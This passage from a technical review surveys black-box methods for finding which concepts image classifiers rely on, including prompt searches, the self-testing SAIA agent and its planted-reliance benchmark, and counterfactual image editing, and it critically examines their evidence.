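It is also unclear how much the search contributed to the 88.6%. The words only have to be good enough for CLIP to sort the images, and a person who looked at a few of the pictures might have guessed "water" and "forest". A comparison with guessed words would settle this. Counting frequent details can also mislead the auditor. If the generator often puts birds on branches for the prompt "a picture of a bird", "branch" will be frequent among the high-scoring pictures even if the classifier ignores branches, so the auditor would have to count branches in the low-scoring pictures too.

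### Which parts of UNBOX matter

In a smaller experiment on ten classes, Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method with and without its global memory and intensity signal. Without either, the match was 0.50 with class names, 0.30 with captions and 0.42 with validation images. Adding only the intensity signal raised the match with captions to 0.60, while the match with class names stayed at 0.50 and the match with validation images barely changed, at 0.40. With both parts, the scores were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.87.

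The global memory clearly helps, at least in combination with the intensity signal, but it was not tested alone. The ten classes must have been easier than average, since the full method reached only 0.64 and 0.49 on all thirty. If the experiment used ResNet50, the other twenty classes averaged about 0.51. With ten classes, the rise from 0.50 to 0.90 presumably means four more correct matches.

### The cost of a search

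Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100s, high-end data-centre processors. One generates the images and queries the classifier, and the other runs the language model. A search that uses all 1,000 steps takes about 4.2 hours per class. At that rate, the comparison on 30 classes, with two networks and three runs, would take 750 hours, and one search for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 174 days. Searches that stop early take much less time, and one that hits the target from the first step ends after two and a half minutes.

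The search makes few queries to the classifier, one per step and one for each single word, while attacks that recover a network's weights need millions. An auditor of a paid service will probably spend more on generating images and rewriting prompts than on queries.

### Searching with gradients

DEXTER calculates how to change its prompt instead of relying on advice from the lookup table. The prompt is a sentence with six gaps, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, fills the gaps. DEXTER places a vector of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the sentence to influence BERT's choices. Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, generates a picture from the finished sentence, and the classifier scores it. DEXTER uses a smooth approximation of the word choice so that every step is differentiable. The gradient of the score can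 therefore pass back through the classifier and the generator to the vector, showing how each number should change.

This signal alone was too weak, so Carnemolla and colleagues also record which word in each gap has had the best average result so far and train the vector to make BERT choose it more often. The classifier assigned 75% of the generated images to the target class with this addition and 12% without it. Optimising a prompt takes about ten minutes per class on three H100s, or half a GPU-hour, compared with 8.3 GPU-hours for a full UNBOX search.

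UNBOX's words nevertheless matched the classes better than DEXTER's in every column of the table above. But UNBOX also used a newer image generator and a far larger language model, so the result doesn't show that queries are better than gradients. No one has run both kinds of search with the same components.

DEXTER's tests, unlike UNBOX's, compare the optimised prompt with the plain class name. For the same 30 classes, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from each and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class. For the 15 classes with core features, the name alone did almost as well as the optimised prompt (86 images against 88). For the 15 classes with spurious features, the optimised prompt raised the count from 43 to 63. So optimisation helped most where the class name leaves out much of what the classifier responds to. The counts varied widely between classes, with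 standard deviations of 31 to 39 in the spurious group, so the gap of 20 is only suggestive.

DEXTER was also tested on a planted bias. Two classifiers were trained to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One was trained on data in which men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older, and the other on balanced data. DEXTER generated 50 images per class, and a language model wrote a report on what they had in common. Participants in a user study rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5, but they already knew about the bias. Each report was also compared with one based on real training images. The similarity was 0.92 and 0.91 for the biased classifier and 0.85 and 0.91 for the balanced one. Because it was high for both, it is weak evidence of whether the reports identified gender as the problem.

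### Searching by selection

A search can also do without both gradients and written advice. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts, combines parts of the best ones and discards the worst. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, used one to find conditions under which classifiers fail to recognise animals. Each prompt follows a template with gaps for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. Each gap has its own word list, so the weather can be sunny, foggy or humid, for example. The search for one animal runs as follows:

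1. It starts with 20 prompts made of random words. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draws pictures of each.
2. Each prompt gets a fitness value, which is the share of its pictures that the classifier gets wrong plus 0.1 times their CLIP similarity to, say, "a photo of a horse".
3. Prompts with a high fitness are more likely to become parents. A new prompt takes each word from one parent or the other, and each word has a 1% chance of changing at random.
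4. Two random words from the weakest prompt leave the word lists. The loop ends after eight generations.

ResNet101, a deeper version of ResNet50, misclassified 84.7% of the pictures generated from the final prompts. The error rate was 36.5% for prompts using random words from the same lists and 4.1% for a plain request for a picture of the animal. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" were common in the successful prompts, and Zhu and colleagues report that these conditions also cause errors in real photographs.

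The search needs only labels. Testing eight pictures per prompt partly makes up for the missing scores, because the error rate can take intermediate values. Three wrong labels out of eight give 0.375, while a single label can only be right or wrong. With eight pictures per prompt, 20 prompts per generation and eight generations, the search would use 1,280 pictures per animal, not many more than UNBOX's 1,000 steps.

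The search can find only words on its lists, which a person or GPT-4 has to write in advance. A prompt also changes up to seven things at once, so a harmless word can survive because it shares a prompt with "foggy". Some of the errors may come from the image generator rather than the classifier. The CLIP term is meant to keep the animal recognisable, but it adds at most 0.1 to the fitness, while one more wrong label out of eight adds 0.125. The algorithm can therefore give a higher score to a picture in which the horse has almost disappeared into the fog.

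PromptAttack, an earlier method described in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), also used text-to-image models to look for systematic errors on rare combinations of properties. Searches that use only a classifier's outputs seem to have remained rare since then. One example is SAIA, an agent that states and tests hypotheses about a classifier. Much of the related work audits image generators instead.

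*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) searches for the kinds of prompts that lead two generators to produce visibly different images. A language model compares some prompts that produce the difference with some that don't, and describes what only the first group has in common. New prompts based on this description are added to the two groups, and the cycle repeats. The same loop could run on a classifier, with high-scoring and low-scoring prompts as the two groups. The language model would then also receive the low-scoring prompts, which UNBOX leaves out of its word list.

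In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) search for concepts that a generator adds to images even though the prompt doesn't mention them, such as a red tie on every president. Their algorithm, EmbGA, blends the vectors of two parent words, sometimes moves the result part of the way towards a random word, and then takes the nearest real word. CLIP scores how well the resulting words fit a set of images from the generator.

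In their comparison, having a language model propose the words gave better results for the same number of candidates but took much longer. With 100 candidates each, two methods that did this had a grounding score of 0.077, while EmbGA had 0.034. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the recovered words relate to the hidden concept.) With a population of 4,000, EmbGA reached 0.088 in 473 seconds, while the language-model methods took 15,319 and 26,868 seconds for their 100 candidates. All of these scores are low, and Zheng and Fang advise treating the results as candidate descriptions.

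EmbGA would not be as fast on a classifier. It scores words against existing images, so each candidate needs only one pass through CLIP's text encoder. A classifier accepts only images, so a population of 4,000 would need 4,000 new images in every generation. A language model that proposes sensible words is more useful when testing each candidate requires a new image.

### Training a model to produce concepts

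UNBOX, DEXTER and the genetic searches leave their language models and generators unchanged. Reinforcement learning can train one of these models on the results. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) trains a language model to write descriptions that CLIP-like models associate with pictures of a given thing. The reward is the average similarity between the description and the pictures, and a penalty keeps the text meaningful. This method requires some pictures to start from and a model that accepts text as well as images, so it can't use an ordinary image classifier to score the descriptions.

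Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2024), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, train the image generator. They begin with about 20 keywords taken from pictures of the class, and a small network learns which keyword to try next. Stable Diffusion generates two groups of images from that keyword, and each group gets a TCAV score. The method treats the higher-scoring group as preferred and updates the generator's weights to make similar images more likely. This repeats until the TCAV score reaches a threshold such as 0.7.

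For "zebra", the method produced stripes, mud and a concept from the keyword "running" whose images showed trees. When 19 machine-learning engineers picked the concepts they thought mattered to the network, all chose stripes and most missed "running". For a CelebA classifier, images from the keyword "female face" mattered more to the class "blonde" than images from "male face". During training, the "male face" images came to show men with long blonde hair.

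An outside auditor cannot run this method as it stands because it relies on TCAV. Taparia and colleagues tried replacing TCAV with the judgements of people and of GPT-4o, who saw only the images. The resulting concepts fitted the class but were not specific to the network. An auditor could try using the average class score, which can be obtained through queries, as the reward. But the generator might then learn to draw better zebras, since a whole zebra will usually score higher than stripes alone. Another difficulty, illustrated by the blonde men, is that the trained generator no longer draws what the keyword describes, so someone has to look at the pictures again and work out what they show.

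## How does an agent test its own hypotheses about a classifier?

The Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA) writes a sentence about what a classifier relies on, then predicts which new images will score high and which low. If the prediction fails, it goes back to experimenting. UNBOX, by contrast, never tests whether the five words it returns for each class predict how the classifier will treat new images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a multimodal language model released in 2024.

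UNBOX searches for anything that raises a class's score, whether or not the object is in the picture, while SAIA keeps the object in the picture and tests what else raises or lowers the score. SAIA might find that a bird detector gives higher scores to birds on beaches, but it doesn't search for empty lakes that score as waterbirds.

MILAN (2021), an early forerunner, described a neuron from the images that activated it most strongly, without running any experiments. MAIA, the agent in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), could run experiments with tools for generating and editing images, but it stopped at its first conclusion. (Researchers still use MAIA agents, for example to label visual concepts in *AnyBottle* (2026).)

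### The hypothesis stage

SAIA experiments by writing short Python programs, which can call on six actions:

- send an image to the classifier and read the score
- retrieve the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection, in this case the top 15 from ImageNet
- generate an image from a text prompt
- edit an image according to an instruction such as "make it winter"
- summarise in words what several images have in common
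- display images, text and scores in a notebook that stays available throughout the experiment

An outside auditor could carry out all six if the service returns scores. Retrieving images would take more than a million queries, because SAIA finds the top 15 by scoring every image in ImageNet, but an auditor could use a smaller collection.

The instructions tell SAIA to look for features that change the score while the object is still present. They suggest four kinds: the setting, the people in the picture, technical properties such as lighting and camera angle, and other spurious correlations. SAIA runs one program at a time, reads the results, updates a list of hypotheses and writes the next program. When it considers every hypothesis confirmed or refuted, it states its conclusion in one sentence.

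Li and colleagues' conference poster shows how SAIA investigated a suit detector. SAIA looked at the highest-scoring images, tested whether the detector gave higher scores to black suits, then tested suits in corporate settings. It concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings.

### The self-evaluation stage

MAIA would have stopped there. SAIA tests the conclusion on new images:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty include the object. Only the first ten include the attribute, and everything else is free to vary.
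2. An image generator draws the twenty pictures, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA keeps the conclusion and stops.
4. If not, SAIA receives all twenty pictures with their prompts and scores, together with ten real images that scored highest. It uses them to write new hypotheses and returns to the first stage.

The suit conclusion failed this test because some suits in corporate settings got low scores and some suits elsewhere got high ones. SAIA then tried suits seen from a 45-degree angle and compared men with women. It concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. The first conclusion was a natural mistake if most of the people in the office pictures were men. In the second evaluation shown on the poster, images predicted to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and images predicted to score low got 0.27,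 0.19 and 0.17.

A failed test can also narrow a conclusion. SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. In the evaluation, bears scored highest when a child was interacting with them. Educational settings without people scored only moderately, and changing the surroundings of a lone bear made little difference. SAIA therefore changed "educational settings" to "child interaction" in its conclusion.

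The benchmark described below includes a teddy bear detector that gives higher scores to pictures with young people. For that detector, the hypothesis "child interaction" would be much closer to the truth than "educational settings" but still not quite right, because the detector responds to the person's age, not to what the person is doing with the bear.

SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and runs at most ten. If no conclusion passes the test, SAIA returns the one that matched the scores best. Ten rounds cost about $3 in language-model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

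### A benchmark with planted reliances

Nobody has a complete list of what most real classifiers rely on, so nobody can check whether SAIA's conclusions about them are right. Li and colleagues therefore assembled 130 object detectors whose reliances are known and fall into 18 types.

| Group | Planted attributes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Five colours, wood, ceramic | 31 |
| Context | Six settings, such as kitchen or beach, and states such as an open umbrella | 40 |
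| Demographic | A woman, a man, a young person or an older person with the object | 30 |
| Counterfactual demographic | The same objects with the opposite gender or age | 30 |

These counts come from the appendix lists and add up to 131, one more than the paper's total. In the demographic group, for instance, an apron detector scores aprons higher when women wear them, while its counterfactual version scores them higher when men do.

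Each model combines two existing networks. Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text, acts as the object detector $O_t$ for object $t$. The attribute detector $A_i$ then checks for attribute $i$. For most attributes this is SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For age and gender it is FairFace, a classifier of faces. The combined score for an image $x$ is:

$$C_{t,i}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if } O_t \text{ does not find the object} \\ O_t(x) & \text{if } O_t \text{ finds the object and } A_i \text{ the attribute} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O_t(x) & \text{if } O_t \text{ finds the object but } A_i \text{ not the attribute} \end{cases}$$

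The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reliance. The paper's main text contradicts itself about it. It describes $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing, but also as larger for stronger reliances. Multiplying by 0.9 would barely lower the score. In the appendix, the accuracy of the models collapses as $\alpha$ rises, and the poster gives the factor as $1-\alpha$. So $\alpha$ is the share of the score that the model loses. (One line of the appendix calls $\alpha = 1$ "no discount", which fits neither the other lines nor the poster.)

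Suppose Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.8, and the planted attribute is a beach. The score stays at 0.8 on a beach, but in a city it falls to 0.40 if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.08 if $\alpha = 0.9$, the two strengths that Li and colleagues tested. A score of 0.08 is within the range for pictures with no bird. This reliance on the background is extreme compared with that of the ordinarily trained waterbird network, which got most images right even on its worst combination of bird and background.

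The benchmark also simplifies the problem by always scoring an empty beach below 0.1, so none of its models detects the object from the background alone. Li and colleagues wrote the reliance in as a rule, whereas a trained positive control would have to learn it from data, along with any other patterns the data contain.

Even here, the planted attribute only partly describes the model. If SigLIP mistakes a sandy car park for a beach, the model does too. Grounding DINO may also be biased, for example towards large objects in the centre of the picture. An agent that reported such a bias would be right about the model, but the benchmark would count its answer as wrong.

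### Measuring how well a description predicts scores

Li and colleagues measure the quality of a description with a predictiveness score. As in the self-evaluation, a language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. A threshold then divides the classifier's actual scores into high and low. The predictiveness score is the share of the twenty images for which prediction and result agree. If $h$ images in the first group and $l$ in the second score above the threshold, it equals:

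$$P = \frac{h + (10 - l)}{20}$$

If eight of the first ten and one of the second ten score high, $P = (8 + 9)/20 = 0.85$. A description unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would produce about as many high scores in both groups. The high scores in the first group and the low scores in the second would then add up to about ten on average, so $P$ would be about 0.5 wherever the threshold lies.

If half of all images score high, a useless description tested on only twenty images still reaches 0.7 or more about 6% of the time. At least one of ten useless descriptions would do so 45% of the time, so an agent that keeps trying until it passes will sometimes pass by luck.

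Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first wrote a description from the highest-scoring images alone, as MILAN does. The second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model but no self-evaluation. The third ran ten such agents on each model and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score, so it could benefit from luck to a similar degree as SAIA.

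SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds at both strengths. It ended above all three alternatives and came close to the score of the correct description, which Li and colleagues included as a ceiling. Since SAIA outperformed the best of ten agents, revising a conclusion in light of its failures seems more useful than starting over several times.

All scores were lower at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at $\alpha = 0.9$. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker reliances are harder to detect. That may be true, but the highest achievable score was also lower. A bird whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 may still be above the threshold, so even the correct description predicts fewer images correctly.

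A more basic reason for caution about these results is that SAIA revises its description until it separates two groups of generated images, and the predictiveness score measures almost the same thing. To check the descriptions independently against the planted reliance, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning to the correct one. They repeated each comparison ten times.

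At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on the alternative, where 50% would mean no preference. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description more often for the stronger reliance than for the weaker one. This modest advantage doesn't show how often SAIA was right. If only SAIA's description was right for 20% of the models, GPT-4 would choose it in about 60% of cases whether the two descriptions were equally good or equally bad for the other 80%.

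*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that comparing a description with a "correct" text is generally unreliable, because many real neurons have no single correct description. This objection is weaker for a benchmark whose makers chose what each classifier relies on, but it would apply to any attempt to score SAIA's descriptions of real classifiers this way.

### Finding a reliance or guessing it

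A language model could guess many of the planted reliances without seeing any scores. If asked what an apron detector might be biased towards, it could well answer "women". SAIA's instructions also include two example conclusions, one about white dogs and one about surfboards on a beach, and both white objects and beach settings are among the planted attributes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with SAIA, tested a similar agent that explains parts of language models. The agent matched the explanations in six published analyses about as well as a language model that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments. Both used Claude Opus 4.1, which showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could infer others from superficial cues.

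The counterfactual models help to show whether SAIA found a model's preference by testing or guessed it from a stereotype. An agent that guessed from the stereotype would be wrong about an apron detector that prefers men. SAIA's predictiveness was lower on these models than on those with the usual pairings, but it still rose over the rounds at both strengths, so SAIA must have learned something from the scores.

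Li and colleagues attribute the lower results to the language model's assumptions, but the image generator may also be responsible. They observed that the generator almost always draws a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector scores women higher, some of the pictures meant to score high could therefore show men, and even a correct description would do badly. Comparing each group with its own ceiling would help to separate the two causes. Another useful test, which Li and colleagues did not run, would use a language model that is given only the object's name and never queries the classifier.

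### When a classifier relies on two attributes

A classifier can rely on more than one attribute. Li and colleagues tested this case with ten more models, built from five pairs of attributes, such as wooden benches and beach settings. Five give the full score only if both attributes are present (AND), and five give it if at least one is (OR). The table shows how many attributes each agent identified.

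| Agent and type of model | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA, AND | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MAIA, AND | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| SAIA, OR | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MAIA, OR | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper reports that SAIA found both attributes in four of the five AND models (80%) and one of the five OR models (20%), while MAIA did not find both in any model. With only five models of each type, these percentages are imprecise. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

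The difference between AND and OR nevertheless makes sense, because the self-evaluation can expose a missing attribute only in the AND models. Suppose SAIA has concluded that a bench detector relies on wooden benches and has missed that the beach setting also matters. The ten pictures that should score high show wooden benches in various places, including one on a beach. The ten that should score low show metal benches, also with one on a beach.

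In the AND model, only the wooden bench on the beach scores high, so $P = (1 + 10)/20 = 0.55$. SAIA sees that nine predictions failed, and the one success suggests what is missing. In the OR model, all ten wooden benches and the metal bench on the beach score high, so $P = (10 + 9)/20 = 0.95$. SAIA would probably stop there, although its description covers only half of what the detector relies on. If none of the metal benches were on a beach, the same description would get a perfect score.

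A high predictiveness score therefore means that the attribute matters in pictures like those in the test. Other attributes may matter as much, as long as they are rare in the group that should score low. (Editing an image that has both attributes doesn't help in the OR model either, since the bench keeps its full score when only one is removed.)

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on OR models because it stops after finding one attribute. This explains only one of SAIA's four failures, since it found neither attribute in the other three. For the bench, it concluded that the detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA probably observed the effect of the wood but attributed it to the bench's style.

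### Errors that the search and the test share

When two properties usually appear together in the generated pictures, as in the park bench example, the test can confirm the wrong one.

Suppose a bird detector relies on bright light, and the generator draws every beach in sunshine. During the search, birds on beaches score high, so SAIA concludes that the detector relies on beaches. The test then compares new pictures of birds on beaches, which are also sunny, with pictures of birds in forests and streets, where the light is duller. The detector's scores separate the two groups almost perfectly. Generating a thousand more pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the generator would make every beach sunny.

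The language model can contribute to the same error. If it misses that brightness might matter, it will neither propose brightness as a hypothesis nor ask for a cloudy beach in the test. Using one language model for both tasks makes this more likely. Li and colleagues say in their main text that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test prompts and FLUX.1-dev generated the images, but in the appendix they list GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, so it is unclear how much the search and the test had in common. If the appendix is right, at least the prompts came from a different model than the hypotheses, though GPT-4o may well miss some of the same things.

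In one test of how SAIA handles a faulty image generator, Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with blank text, so the pictures had nothing to do with the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, sometimes by editing a real photograph instead.

The other test used a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. Li and colleagues replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with either "a man" or "a woman", and varied the share of "a man" from 0% to 100% across runs. SAIA found the reliance on men every time. It needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, presumably because nearly all the pictures then scored high, leaving little to compare.

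Anyone who compares the pictures with the prompts can see both faults. But a sunny beach matches the prompt "a bird on a beach", so SAIA would have no reason to question it. The ten real images that SAIA receives after a failed test offer some protection, because real photographs include cloudy beaches. In this example, though, the test passes, so SAIA doesn't receive them.

### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

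Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used networks in which nobody had planted a reliance. They used the first, CLIP, as a classifier by comparing each image with a text such as "A picture of a scientist". The second was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers best from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

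Li and colleagues also checked the conclusions about these networks on real photographs, some with the attribute and some without. The table gives the average scores with and without the attribute.

| Network and object | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
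| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All ten comparisons go in the predicted direction, so the generator alone is unlikely to have produced the effects. However, the gaps differ in size between generated images and real photographs. CLIP's gaps are all smaller in real photographs, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears (0.01 instead of 0.06), while YOLOv8's gaps are much larger. Generated images would therefore have given a poor estimate of how strongly either network relies on these attributes in practice.

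Whether a network's reliance on a feature is a fault depends on how the network is used, and Li and colleagues leave that judgement to its users. A classroom is reasonable evidence that the adult in a picture is a teacher, since teachers don't look different from other adults, but a car that detects pedestrians mainly on crosswalks is dangerous.

The finding about pedestrians is therefore the most important of the five, but it is unclear which attribute it concerns. The paper names crosswalks, while the poster describes people seen from the side as they walk across a street. People on a crosswalk are usually walking and in full view, while people elsewhere may be standing, far away or half hidden by a parked car, any of which could lower the score. To measure the effect of the crosswalk itself, an auditor would need two versions of the same street scene that differ only in whether there is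 a crosswalk.

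## How do edited images show that a concept changes the output?

An auditor who wants to know whether a crosswalk helps a classifier detect pedestrians can take one street photograph, paint over the crosswalk and compare the two scores. The edited picture is a counterfactual image, a version of an image in which one concept is meant to change and the rest to stay the same. If $x$ is the original and $x_{-c}$ is the version without concept $c$, the effect of the concept on the score for class $k$ is:

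$$E_c(x) = f_k(x) - f_k(x_{-c})$$

If the pedestrian scores 0.60 with the crosswalk and 0.35 without it, the effect of the crosswalk is 0.25. One pair of images gives the effect in only one picture, so auditors average over many pairs. The measure $R$ for the waterbird classifier was an average of this kind, but its images were made with cut-out birds instead of an image editor.

### Three conditions for a causal effect

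Only the image differs between the two queries, so the edit must have caused any change in the score (unless the service adds noise to its answers). Whether the crosswalk caused it depends on three conditions:

1. The edit changes the concept. If faint white stripes remain on the road, the measured effect will probably be too small.
2. The edit changes nothing else that affects the score. If the editor also darkens the pedestrian's legs, and that alone costs 0.15, the crosswalk may account for only 0.10 of the 0.25.
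3. The edited image is believable. A grey smear on the road could lower the score simply because nothing in the training data looked like it.

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) set a stricter third condition: the new combination of properties must occur naturally in the dataset. They point out that it would not help a loan applicant to hear that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. But an auditor looking for spurious features needs unusual combinations. A mallard in a forest is rare in the Waterbirds training images, yet it exposes the classifier's reliance on water. The edited image has to look like something a camera could record, even if the training data contain nothing similar.

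### Moving along a generator's latent directions

Some early methods edited images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder redraws the image from that list. If one of the numbers controls the length of a pen stroke, changing that number makes the stroke longer or shorter.

*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) represents each concept $i$ in the VAE's latent vector as $\gamma_i \alpha_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1 and $\alpha_i$ describes the concept's form, such as the length of a stroke. For a classifier of the handwritten letters A to F, the method found switches for a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. The classifier labelled an E as an F when the VAE redrew it without the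 bottom stroke, as a C without the middle stroke, and as a B with an added right stroke.

Tran and colleagues summarise many such edits by counting transitions. If the classifier labels 100 images as E, and labels 80 of them as C after the middle stroke is removed, the transition probability from E to C is 0.8.

The training objective used by Tran and colleagues favours switches that strongly influence the output, but such switches don't always explain the classifier's decisions. In a test on handwritten digits without further constraints, one switch replaced 4s, 7s and 9s with 1s, which had a large effect but didn't show how the classifier recognises a 1. They therefore penalise switches that alter many pixels, and switches that add ink in one place while removing it in another.

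StylEx, also from 2021, used a GAN instead of a VAE and worked on photographs. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to medical images in four steps:

1. They train a generator to redraw each training image so that the picture and the classifier's response to it stay the same. The response includes the activations in the classifier's hidden layers, which helps to preserve subtle details that the classifier uses.
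2. The generator has a long list of style coordinates, numbers that control properties of the picture. For each image, they raise and lower every coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and record the new score.
3. They rank the coordinates by the share of images whose score changes by more than 0.15. They discard coordinates that move the score in opposite directions, because these tend to distort the image.
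4. People look at the edited images and work out what each coordinate changes.

The filter in step 3 could also discard a genuine feature. For example, glasses might make an age classifier rate young faces as older and old faces as younger.

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, start with the names, so no one has to interpret coordinates afterwards. Their method, DiffEx, has a multimodal language model look at a few sample images and write a hierarchy of attributes. For birds, the top level lists parts such as the beak, the next level lists properties such as beak colour, and the last lists values such as yellow. LEDITS++, an existing editing tool, then uses a diffusion model to add or remove an attribute according to a text instruction. If $x_i^{s}$ is image $i$ after an edit of attribute $s$, the attribute's influence is the change in the average score:

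$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(x_i^{s}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(x_i)\right|$$

DiffEx uses a beam search because there are too many combinations to test. It scores the top-level groups, keeps a fixed number of the best ones above a threshold, and adds attributes from the next level to each. It keeps an added attribute only if the attribute increases the influence.

DiffEx found that adding a collar makes one pet classifier more likely to output "dog", and that adding a tractor or a dirt road makes another classifier more likely to label a scene "rural". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training data. In a user study on birds, participants identified the correct attribute 88.4% of the time from DiffEx's images, 76.5% from StylEx's and 53% from Grad-CAM heatmaps. These figures measure how easily people recognise the attribute,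 which is useful to an auditor, but they don't measure how much the attribute changes the classifier's output.

Participants also rated how well the edits left other attributes unchanged. The average was about 3.2 for both birds and faces, apparently out of 5. This rating is direct evidence on the second condition, and it suggests that many edits also changed something else. The influence score has a different weakness, which is that opposite effects cancel out when averaged. If glasses raised the score by 0.3 for half of the faces and lowered it by 0.3 for the other half, their influence would be zero.

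### Removing an object

OCCAM, a method from Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, edits real photographs by deleting things from them:

1. Gemma 3, a multimodal language model from Google, lists concepts that it finds in the photograph.
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts text, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. OCCAM drops any concept for which SAM 3 finds no region.
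3. LaMa, an inpainting model, erases one region at a time and fills the gap to match the surroundings.
4. The classifier scores each edited image. The effect of the concept is the drop in the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which uses a network's activations and gradients to locate concepts. They took photographs from Broden, a collection with segmentation labels for 1,197 concepts, and removed the regions each method marked. The table shows how far the score dropped, as a percentage of the original score, on 15,380 images per network.

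| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM / OCCAM | Largest drop in each image, CE-FAM / OCCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2 / 47.2 | 84.1 / 93.9 |
| ResNet18 | 49.1 / 51.8 | 87.8 / 95.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2 / 49.7 | 87.0 / 96.2 |

OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, but the drops in score are harder to interpret. The list of concepts often includes the main object, and a photograph of a macaw with the macaw removed no longer shows a macaw, so a drop of 94% is unsurprising. Larger regions also tend to cause larger drops, and Russo and colleagues excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of the image. The percentages also count every rise in the score as a drop of zero, so two concepts that changed the score by +10% and −10% would have an average drop of 5%.

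A second test used ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with masks of the labelled object. OCCAM located the object in 68% of cases for ResNet50, 68% for ResNet18 and 66% for ViT-B/16, compared with 74%, 53% and 78% for CE-FAM. OCCAM's results for the two ResNets are the same to two decimal places on all three measures, probably because SAM 3 draws the regions without using the classifier. The test uses only the concept closest in meaning to the correct label, so it does not measure whether OCCAM finds spurious features in the background.

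Russo and colleagues checked whether the inpainting itself lowered the scores by calculating the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original and edited images. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and zero means that they match. The distances were 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, which they take as evidence that inpainting did not cause the drops. But FID describes whole sets of images and can stay low even if every image has a small flaw where the concept was. A more direct check would be to inpaint a region of the same size that contains nothing of interest and see how far the score falls.

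The measured effect also depends on what replaces the concept, as it did with the swapped waterbird backgrounds. For example, LaMa might fill a pond with grass in one photograph and sand in another.

OCCAM can only test concepts that occupy a region of the image, which excludes brightness and camera angle. Erasing a region can also be misleading. For the class "volleyball", one of the most influential concepts for SigLIP was "youth". Erasing that region presumably erases a young player, so the change in output does not show that age matters. To test age, an auditor would have to replace the player with an older one, which is the kind of edit DiffEx makes.

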